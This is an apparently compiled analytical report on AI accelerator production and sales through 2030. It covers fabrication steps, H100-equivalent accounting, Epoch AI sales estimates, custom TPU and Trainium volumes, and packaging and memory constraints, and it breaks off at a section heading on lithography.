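# AI accelerator production through 2030 and the share one training run can use

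## How AI accelerators are made and counted

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. To train a large AI model, a developer links thousands of accelerators and runs them on one job for weeks or months. This job is a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. One addition or multiplication is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

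*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that about 40% of past growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips. Further growth in the number of chips per run through 2030 will depend on how many chips a few manufacturers can make, and on how many of them a single developer can buy, connect and keep working.

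### From wafer to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design accelerators and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading accelerators. TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines deposit a thin layer of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed coating leaves exposed. They repeat this cycle over hundreds of steps, building first the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. The wafer stays whole during these steps, so all the chips on it form together.

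Testing and cutting the finished wafer takes another one to four weeks and leaves a few dozen usable rectangles of silicon, called logic dies. The fraction of dies that work is called the yield. A logic die calculates quickly but stores little, so it needs a large memory close by. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the stacked dies.

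The memory makers ship these stacks to TSMC for packaging, which joins separate dies into one component. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), in which the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the die and the stacks. If packaging fails, TSMC discards the logic die and the memory along with the package.

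A finished package goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. Assemblers then mount it on a circuit board, put the board in a server and the server in a rack. The most common rack for Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs. The accelerator can be used for training only after a data centre has connected, powered and cooled the rack.

Estimates of how long these steps take vary. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that logic fabrication happens roughly 16 weeks before shipment and CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before. In a later methodology, Epoch AI keeps the 8 weeks for packaging, with a range of 6 to 10, but shortens the logic lag to 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. This logic lag starts when the wafer is complete, so it excludes the time the wafer spends in the factory.

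The last stage, from a chip's sale to its first useful work, is the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes it takes between half a quarter and two quarters, but notes that detailed evidence is lacking. Its best single source is CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, which reported an installation time of about three months and had cut it to "within weeks" by late 2025. New designs can take longer. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems waited months after delivery to use them because the racks overheated.

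With 16 weeks for logic and one quarter for installation, about seven months pass between fabrication and use. A training run that starts on 1 January 2030 would therefore need logic dies that TSMC fabricated by about June 2029. Much of what the factories make in 2030 will come too late for any run that begins that year.

### The H100-equivalent

The number of accelerators is a poor measure of computing power because one new chip may have as much as several older ones. The usual solution is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second (teraFLOP/s), then multiplies by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents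 (H100e).

Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists a peak of 3,958 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, twice the figure above. The larger number assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. Without sparsity the values halve, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. H100e counts use the lower, "dense" figure.

The number of bits matters more. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. If that rule held for every chip, the ratio of any two chips' speeds would be the same in every format, and the choice of format would not matter when comparing them.

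Rubin, the Nvidia generation that began shipping in 2026, does not follow this rule. The table compares Nvidia's published figures for peak dense throughput on one Rubin GPU with those for the H100. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s.

| Arithmetic | One Rubin GPU | One H100 | H100s per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 petaFLOP/s | 0.99 petaFLOP/s | 4.0 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 1.98 petaFLOP/s | 8.8 |
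| 4-bit (training) | 35 petaFLOP/s | no 4-bit mode; 1.98 at 8-bit | 17.7 |

The same million Rubin GPUs thus count as 4 million, 9 million or 18 million H100s, depending on which speeds are compared. Going from 16 to 8 bits makes a Rubin more than four times as fast but only doubles the H100's speed. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin at 4 bits, but that is a sparse figure for inference (running a finished model). Dividing it by the H100's dense speed would inflate the count to 25 million.

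The right row depends on the number format the training run uses. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the major laboratories now use 8-bit formats widely for both training and inference. Unless qualified, H100e refers to dense 8-bit operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which projects that the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips, instead measures performance in 16-bit FLOP/s. Comparing its projections with H100e figures without converting could introduce an error of a factor of two or more.

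Even in the right number format, H100e measures a chip's theoretical peak speed. Actual speed also depends on how fast data moves in and out of memory and between chips. The difference can be large for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A better score for inference is little guide to training, where estimates still usually start from peak operations and correct them by a measured efficiency.

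### Capacity, output, sales and stock

Announcements about the chip industry mix up several quantities that differ by large factors. Capacity is the rate at which a plant can work at a given moment, and output is what it makes over a period. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but industry analysts put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. A steady climb between the midpoints of those ranges gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Multiplying the later rate by twelve gives about 840,000, which is too high because the plants reached that rate only in December. For accelerators shipped in 2025, the relevant period starts and ends eight weeks earlier, when capacity was lower, and Epoch AI's first estimate for that period was 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Some of this capacity may have stood idle. Epoch AI cannot separate idle capacity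 from the purchases of companies it does not track, so it leaves both in a residual called "Other".

Output exceeds sales when finished chips go unsold. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, leaving the company with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 that it could not sell. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s, a later version of the H100, at the end of that year. Those chips had used wafers, memory and packaging but had brought in no revenue, so they are missing from most sales estimates, which start from revenue. Epoch AI, for example, divides Nvidia's income from each type of chip by an estimated price. Company statements offer a check on such estimates but need close reading. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, but he was counting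 dies. Each package holds two, so buyers had received three million packages.

The most important distinction for estimating the size of a training run is between annual output and installed stock. Annual output is the compute that factories add in one year. The installed stock, which a run draws on, is all the accelerators operating at one moment, whatever year they were made. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Because sales are growing fast, a large share of these had been sold in the previous few months and may not have been installed yet. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

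Growth also fixes the proportion between stock and flow. The compute that companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose annual output keeps growing by a constant factor g and no chip is ever retired. The stock is then the sum of this year's output, last year's (smaller by a factor of g), the year before's, and so on:

stock = latest year's output × g / (g − 1)

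If annual output grows 2.5 times a year (g = 2.5), the installed stock is 1.7 times the latest year's output, and chips made in the last two years make up 84% of it. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the stock would eventually settle at three times annual output. A slowdown in production therefore affects the installed stock only gradually.

Epoch AI ignores retirements in its totals. By the same sum, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of the stock at g = 2.5, so scrapping all of them would hardly change the total. At g = 1.5 they make up 20%. Ignoring retirements is therefore harmless for 2026, but it could noticeably overstate the 2030 stock if growth slows before then.

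### The run-compute equation

The size of a training run is a product of six factors:

**run compute = installed stock in H100e × run share × FLOP/s per H100e × utilisation × effective training time × duration**

The run share is the fraction of the world's installed compute that one training run uses. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak FLOP/s that training achieves while the run is active; chips lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from one another. Effective training time is the fraction of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that it keeps. Hardware failures reduce this fraction by stopping large runs and forcing them to repeat work. Duration is in seconds.

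Take a world with 10 million H100e installed and a run that uses 1% of them, or 100,000. Round the H100's 8-bit peak to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Assume, for illustration only, a utilisation of 40% and an effective training time of 90%, and let the run last 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

10⁷ × 0.01 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 0.9 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For scale, Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

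The third factor depends on the chip and the number format used in training. In 16-bit training, H100s provide 0.99 petaFLOP/s per H100e, half their 8-bit rate. Rubin GPUs provide only 0.45, because H100e are counted by 8-bit speed and Rubin slows down more than the H100 when it switches from 8-bit to 16-bit. A forecast that still uses 0.99 after the fleet changes from H100s to Rubin GPUs will overstate the compute of a 16-bit run by more than a factor of two.

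The date of the run also matters, because the equation uses the stock available during the run. If that stock grows 2.5 times a year, it will be nearly 60% larger for a run in July 2030 than for one in January 2030, even if every other factor is equal.

The predicted size of a training run is the product of four estimates (chip sales, run share, utilisation and duration), so their errors multiply. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If the other three estimates were equally uncertain and all four errors were independent, the errors would partly cancel, and the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. If all four estimates were too high by a factor of 1.5, the predicted run would be five times too large.

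## How much accelerator compute was sold from 2022 to 2026

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them in that year. The total is an estimate because none of the companies regularly publishes the number of accelerators it sells. Epoch AI's sales database is the fullest public attempt to estimate these sales, and it covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon.

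### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells the most compute and discloses the most about it. Every quarter it reports revenue from computing products for data centres, which came to $102 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025 and $111 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI deducts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip types, relying mainly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors.

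Epoch AI divides this revenue by chip prices from press reports and analysts. It uses a 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. For the two main versions of Blackwell, the next generation, it uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the later B300.

Epoch AI combines these uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the estimate is 541,000 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

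Huang's shipment figures through October 2025, which exclude sales to China, were 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, 15% too low.

The Hopper result is the weaker test, because Epoch AI had used Huang's statement to set its assumed prices. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion for 4 million GPUs, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue assigns Hopper about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million GPUs at that price. Epoch AI therefore raised its assumed prices, partly to bring the count closer to 4 million.

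The Blackwell shortfall remains unexplained. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high. One Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so changing the estimates to match both of Huang's numbers would add a net 0.9 million H100e, about 5% of all the compute sold by then.

The evidence for most of the other designers is more limited. The shares below come from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of January 2026, with a later correction for Amazon.

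| Designer | Share of H100e sold, January–September 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | Reported revenue, estimated prices |
| Google | 20% | Revenue of its partner Broadcom, estimated production costs |
| Amazon | 6% | Amazon's own count of Trainium2 chips |
| AMD | 5% | Estimated part of data-centre revenue, estimated prices |
| Huawei | 4% | Outside analysts' estimates |

Epoch AI first estimated, largely from the size of Amazon's data centres, that the company had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Google, the second-largest AI chip designer, has not published a comparable count.

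### Sales by year

| Year | Compute sold (H100e) | Growth on previous year | Spending on chips (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 4.6× | $39 billion |
| 2024 | 5.2 million | 4.0× | $120 billion |
| 2025 | 13.5 million | 2.6× | $196 billion |

The compute figures for 2022 to 2024 sum the medians in Epoch AI's January table, with Trainium2 reduced to its corrected level. The 2022 figure leaves out Nvidia's sales in January and Google's before October. Growth in 2024 looks faster than it was because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from that year. For Nvidia and Google alone, sales rose 3.1× in 2024.

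Nvidia's numbers in the January table stop in late October, so the 2025 figure also uses Epoch AI's later spending data, which cover the whole fourth quarter. Buyers spent $15.5 billion on B200s and $32.0 billion on B300s that quarter. At average prices of $37,000 and $43,000, that is about 1.2 million Blackwell GPUs, or 2.9 million H100e. Including other chips, the total is about 4.4 million H100e for the quarter and 13.6 million for the year.

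Subtracting cumulative totals gives nearly the same answer. Companies had sold 6.8 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 20 million by the end of 2025, a difference of 13.2 million. A baseline of 13.5 million for 2025 fits both calculations. Epoch AI's own published figure for the year is less precise, at "over 10M".

Nvidia's intervals are fairly narrow because its revenue is public. If every estimate for the third quarter of 2025 were wrong in the same direction, the total would be about 3.0 million H100e at the low ends of the intervals and 4.5 million at the high ends, compared with a median of 3.7 million. The same margin of about 20% would put the cumulative total for 2025 between 16 and 24 million. The range would be narrower if errors partly cancel, but it also leaves out mistakes that the model does not anticipate, such as the one over Trainium2.

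Sales in the first half of 2026 were nearly as large as in all of 2025. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that the total 8-bit compute of all chips sold to date grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. That would have raised the total from about 12.3 million H100e to about 32 million, some 12 million more than at the end of 2025. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5× a year, sales in 2026 will add about 32 million H100e and bring the cumulative total to about 52 million.

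### More chips or faster chips

Sales of accelerator compute grew in 2024 mainly because companies sold more accelerators, and in 2025 mainly because the accelerators were faster. Only the data for Nvidia and Google go back far enough to compare both years. In the third quarter of 2024, the two companies sold 2.5 times as many accelerators as a year earlier, and the average one was 5% faster. In the third quarter of 2025, they sold 1.1 times as many as a year earlier, and the average one was 2.8 times as fast. By then Nvidia had replaced Hopper with Blackwell, and Google had moved from a small TPU worth 0.2 H100e to one worth 0.9.

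Nvidia's GPU sales understate the growth in how much silicon it used. Between those two quarters of 2024 and 2025, its GPU sales fell by 3% while the compute it sold rose 2.9×. The number of dies rose 1.8×, because each Blackwell GPU has two logic dies and each Hopper has one, and the compute per die rose 1.6×. More than half of the growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale) therefore came from making more dies, which requires more wafers.

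Buyers also spent 1.6 times as much on chips in 2025 as in 2024, and each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much 8-bit compute. Epoch AI found that compute per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced earlier ones, for an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, and the B300 scores higher on it than on a count of 8-bit compute.

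Growth in 2026 comes from higher chip shipments as well as new designs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and that the compute in those shipments doubled.

### Whether growth has slowed

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute sales had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. In October, Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, put the rate since 2024 at about 2.5× a year. The longer period has a higher average because it includes 2023, when growth was roughly 6×.

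Both rates describe quarterly sales, but they cover different periods. Growth of 6× in one year followed by 2.5× a year for two years averages 3.35× a year. The January rate therefore combines a surge with the slower growth that followed.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which data are included. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the quarterly totals, the last of which was incomplete. Fitting the same kind of trend to all 16 quarters in the January table gives 3.4× a year, and leaving out the incomplete quarter gives 3.9×. Including only Nvidia and Google in the second fit lowers the rate to 3.5×, because the other designers no longer add a jump in 2024. Epoch AI thought the late entry of these designers made little difference, because it estimated that they made less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its January table, however, they supply 25% of the compute sold that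 quarter, or about 19% after the correction to Trainium2.

Growth still slows after 2023 under each of these adjustments. Nvidia's and Google's combined sales grew 5.9× between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, then 2.9× over the following year. The first rate was exceptional because ChatGPT's release had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and because sales started from only 90,000 H100e a quarter, about a fiftieth of the level three years later. An older Epoch AI estimate put growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at 2.3× a year since 2019. That figure measures growth in the stock of computing power, not in sales as the 2.5× does, but it suggests that growth since 2024 is close to the longer-run pace.

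A further slowdown since 2024 is much less certain. Epoch AI sees some evidence of one, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. A lull is plausible because the B200 and B300 have the same H100e rating, so once Blackwell had replaced Hopper, Nvidia could sell more H100e only by selling more GPUs. Each Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e, compared with 2.5 for Blackwell, but Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026. Sales figures for Rubin's first few quarters should help show whether the underlying rate has changed.

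By 2030, five years of growth at 3.3× a year would produce four times as much annual output as five years at 2.5×. The higher rate depends on repeating the surge of 2023, so 2.5× is the better summary of recent growth.

### What the estimates leave out

The database omits several designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the start-up Cerebras. Epoch AI believes that the accelerators it does not track make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If their share of 2025 sales was also below 10%, including them would raise the baseline of 13.5 million H100e by less than 1.5 million.

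The limited evidence on these companies suggests a smaller addition. Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips by March 2026, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100. It then wrote off $361 million of related inventory, so it probably sold far fewer.

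Chinese production is harder to measure. The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend accelerators at 200,000 chips, the brokerage Bernstein at 700,000, and the research firm SemiAnalysis at about 805,000. The lowest figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI uses 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives the most detail, and warns against taking its uncertainty intervals for Huawei too literally. Cambricon, the other Chinese designer in Epoch AI's data, sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025, equivalent to only 29,000 H100e.

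Even a large error in the count of Huawei's chips would barely change the world total, because 800,000 Ascends equal only about 0.53 million H100e. Halving the count would lower 2025 sales by 2%. The error would matter much more for China's total. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States.

Smuggling makes it less certain where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. The designers had already sold these chips elsewhere, so smuggling changes national shares but not the world total.

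## Accelerators designed by Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

Chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves supplied about a quarter of the accelerator compute sold in the first nine months of 2025. Meta and OpenAI now have their own designs too. Custom accelerators cost these companies much less than Nvidia's GPUs. But TSMC makes both on the same production lines, with the same kinds of memory and packaging, so making more custom chips does not always increase the world's total supply of accelerators.

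### How the arrangement works

The buyer sets the chip's architecture, and a design partner turns it into a physical layout that a factory can make. For Google's TPU, the partner is mainly Broadcom, which also orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google (Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data describes this division of work). Google has since added MediaTek as a second partner, according to TrendForce. Amazon does more of the work on its Trainium chips itself, through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. Its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Broadcom also works on Meta's MTIA chips and on Jalapeno, OpenAI's first accelerator.

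Most of the saving from designing chips in-house is profit that Nvidia would otherwise have made. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, also known as Ironwood, or $5,200 per H100e. Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100e. Nvidia's B200 costs $37,000, or nearly $15,000 per H100e. Manufacturing costs differ much less, at about $2,500 per H100e for the B200 and $2,000 to $2,400 for the TPUv7. Broadcom keeps perhaps 60% of the TPU's price as gross margin (what remains after the cost of production), and Nvidia keeps at least 75% on its GPUs. The comparison somewhat overstates the TPU's cost advantage, because Nvidia's prices may include some server parts and the TPU's price excludes Google's own design work.

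In return, the buyer must pay for a design team and risk a chip arriving late. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September 2026 that his company was already shipping its version of Google's next TPU, the 8i, while MediaTek's 8t was behind despite an earlier start. Tan was talking about a competitor, but the example shows why a buyer might want two partners.

Custom chips can also be more specialised. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan describing Ironwood, the 8i and Jalapeno in terms of inference, and MTIA as a chip for inference and recommendations. Epoch AI, however, classes Ironwood as a training chip. Even chips used only for inference can add to training capacity, because a company that moves its inference to them can free its GPUs for training. Still, some custom accelerators in the installed stock may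 not be usable in a training run.

### Volumes

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly TPU estimates and uses its corrected figures for Trainium2.

| Year | TPUs | TPU compute (H100e) | Trainium2 chips | Trainium2 compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 million | 0.2 million | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 0.7 million | 0.3 million | 0.2 million |
| 2025 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 0.7 million |
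| 2026, January–September | 1.7 million | 3.8 million | no full estimate | no full estimate |

The TPU data for 2025 stop on 2 November, so the table assumes that October's pace continued through December. Amazon's earlier chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, were slower than Trainium2. Estimates of how many of them Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, but even a million would equal only about 0.2 million H100e. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI projects 390,000 Trainium chips, give or take 30%. It treats them all as Trainium2, although Amazon had already begun making the newer Trainium3.

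Google's compute has recently grown through faster chips. It received fewer TPUs in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but they supplied twice the compute. Over half of the 2026 compute came in the third quarter. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, which supplied 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's compute. If total sales of accelerator compute stayed on their 2.5× trend, TPUs made up a little under a quarter of the compute sold.

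Broadcom's accounts roughly support this estimate. In the fiscal quarter that ended on 2 August, its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion, and 73% of that, or $12.2 billion, came from custom accelerators. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion of the $12.2 billion, leaving $2.6 billion for other customers and for any TPUs that cost more.

Nobody publishes a count of Meta's MTIA chips, but Meta makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Meta reported paying Broadcom about $987 million in 2024. As a rough estimate, that would have bought about 370,000 chips, or 73,000 H100e, if an MTIA chip had the price and speed of Google's small TPUv5e ($2,700 and 0.2 H100e). This is between 1% and 2% of the compute sold that year. OpenAI's Jalapeno first shipped in mid-2026, and Broadcom has not said how many it delivered.

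DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that shipments of custom chips will exceed those of GPUs for the first time in 2027, by 15.3 million to 10.7 million. It expects Google's shipments to rise 134% to 8.0 million and Nvidia's to rise 18% to 9.1 million. The Google forecast may be too high. Its growth rate implies that Google will ship 3.4 million TPUs in 2026, and given Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters, 1.7 million of those would have to ship in the fourth.

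Google is also further behind Nvidia in total computing power than in number of chips. If half of Nvidia's 9.1 million GPUs were Rubins and half were Blackwells, they would equal about 51 million H100e. To match that, Google's 8.0 million TPUs would have to average 6.4 H100e each, nearly three times the speed of a TPUv7.

### Commitments for 2027 and 2028

Broadcom describes its largest deals in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power the chips will need. The table combines MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* from June with the September forecasts in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

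| Buyer | Order or agreement | Plan or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 GW of TPUs from 2027, with conditions | a further 10 GW in 2028 |
| OpenAI | 1.3 GW in 2027 | more than 5 GW of Jalapeno and its successor; 10 GW by 2029 |
| Meta | 1 GW, with deliveries from the second half of 2027 | 3 GW by the end of 2028, including the first 1 GW |

The plans for OpenAI and Meta, 2.3 GW in total, are the most certain. Tan called OpenAI's 1.3 GW a "contractual commitment", and Broadcom has received Meta's order for the first gigawatt. Anthropic's 5 GW is less certain. According to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*, Broadcom's securities filing makes Anthropic's use of the added capacity depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. The amount has also changed, from the roughly 3.5 GW Anthropic gave in April to the 5 GW Tan gave in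 June. Every figure in the last column is a plan that the buyer could still scale back.

Google has made a long-term commitment as well, but Tan would describe it only as a "very substantial dollar amount".

It is also uncertain how buyers will pay for these chips. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* calls the funding of the largest deals "murky". Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, which closed in June, covers only 1 GW for Anthropic.

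To convert gigawatts into chips, take the gigawatt of Ironwood that Broadcom is delivering to Anthropic in 2026. One Ironwood draws up to 960 watts. A data centre needs roughly twice the power of its accelerators, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, because servers, networking and cooling use the rest:

1 GW ÷ (960 W × 2) ≈ 520,000 chips ≈ 1.2 million H100e

If Broadcom's gigawatt figures count only the accelerators' power, the estimate doubles to about a million chips, or 2.4 million H100e. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, which would fit this reading, though that total may include chips beyond the first gigawatt.

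Broadcom's revenue forecast fits the lower figure better. The company expects about $115 billion from AI chips in its 2027 fiscal year. If custom accelerators remain 73% of that, they will bring in $84 billion, enough for 7 million chips at Ironwood's price. The 7.3 GW in the table's middle column would alone require 3.8 million Ironwoods on the first reading and 7.6 million on the second, which would exceed the 7 million and leave none for Google.

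At 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, 7.3 GW is about 9 million H100e, or roughly 11% of what the industry would sell in 2027 if sales keep growing 2.5× a year. The true figure is probably higher, because Anthropic and OpenAI will buy newer chips that should deliver more computing per watt. Some of the chips may also come into use after 2027. Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, but warned that memory shortages and unfinished buildings could delay their use.

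### Whether custom chips add to world output

When a component is sold out, making more custom chips means making fewer of other accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, so extra TPUs that quarter meant fewer chips for other companies. Google got about three times as many chips from each CoWoS wafer in 2025 as Nvidia did, so it took roughly three extra TPUs to displace one Nvidia GPU. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and the four companies' share fell to 83% in the second quarter, which for a while left room to make more custom chips without making fewer GPUs. By the fourth quarter the same four companies were using 97% of the world's HBM, so memory had become the limit.

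TSMC does not publish how it divides its capacity, but Epoch AI has estimated the split for 2025. Amazon's packaging share below is the four companies' combined 87% minus the shares of the other three.

| Designer | Share of CoWoS capacity, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 | Share of H100e sold, January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% | 65% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 20% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | 5% |
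| Amazon | 7% | 6% | 6% |

Outside estimates of packaging are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put AMD's use at 52,000 wafers in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. JP Morgan's figure for Broadcom, 96,000 wafers, is higher than Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, possibly because it includes chips for Meta.

Google got more compute out of its components than Nvidia did. Over the whole year, Google sold about 33 H100e for each CoWoS wafer it used, compared with 24 for Nvidia. The gap in memory was wider, with about 960 H100e per million dollars of HBM for Google and 370 for Nvidia. Nvidia's figures are too low because it had also used components in chips that it had not yet sold. But even if counting those chips raised Nvidia's compute by 40%, it would only match Google on packaging and would still be far behind on memory.

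Moving HBM from Nvidia to Google in 2025 would therefore have raised the world total in H100e, even with no increase in HBM production. Moving it to Amazon would have made little difference. Google's advantage came largely from the TPUv6e, a low-cost inference chip with relatively little memory, which H100e does not measure. That advantage may not last, because the TPU 8i has more memory than Ironwood and each Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e. By 2027, moving some components from Nvidia to Google could lower the total.

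The growth of custom chips has not yet reduced Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity or HBM. Google's use of CoWoS rose from 51,000 wafers in 2024 to 81,000 in 2025, but its share of capacity fell from about 15% to 13%. Nvidia's share of capacity rose from 53% to 59%, and its share of HBM rose from 46% to 69%. TSMC expanded capacity fast enough for both companies to get more, and Nvidia took most of the increase.

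The division of TSMC's advanced capacity may now be shifting. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still had most of it in September, but that Amazon's Annapurna had obtained more 3 nm wafers. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). All these lines are short of capacity, so a larger share for one designer leaves less for the others until TSMC builds more.

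Custom chips increase total accelerator production when their buyers outbid companies that make other products. There is most room for this in logic wafers, because the four designers used only about 10% of advanced-node supply in 2025. Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3 nm family than all four combined. However, taking wafers from phones does not help unless memory and packaging are also available.

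Large orders can also persuade suppliers to expand. Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI chip orders in one quarter of 2026, nearly three times what it shipped, and says it has secured supply through its 2028 fiscal year. How much of the resulting expansion is due to custom chips depends on what buyers would have ordered otherwise. If Anthropic would have ordered as many GPUs from Nvidia, suppliers would have had much the same reason to expand. Broadcom's investment in its own production more clearly adds capacity. It expects a facility in Singapore to ease a shortage of substrates, the layered boards beneath chip packages, in fiscal 2027. DIGITIMES lists substrates among the parts most likely to limit shipments that year.

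A forecast of world output should therefore include custom chips in the total that the supply of wafers, packaging and memory allows. Adding Broadcom's gigawatts to a total that already uses all of that supply would count the same components twice.

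## Leading-edge wafers and lithography machines

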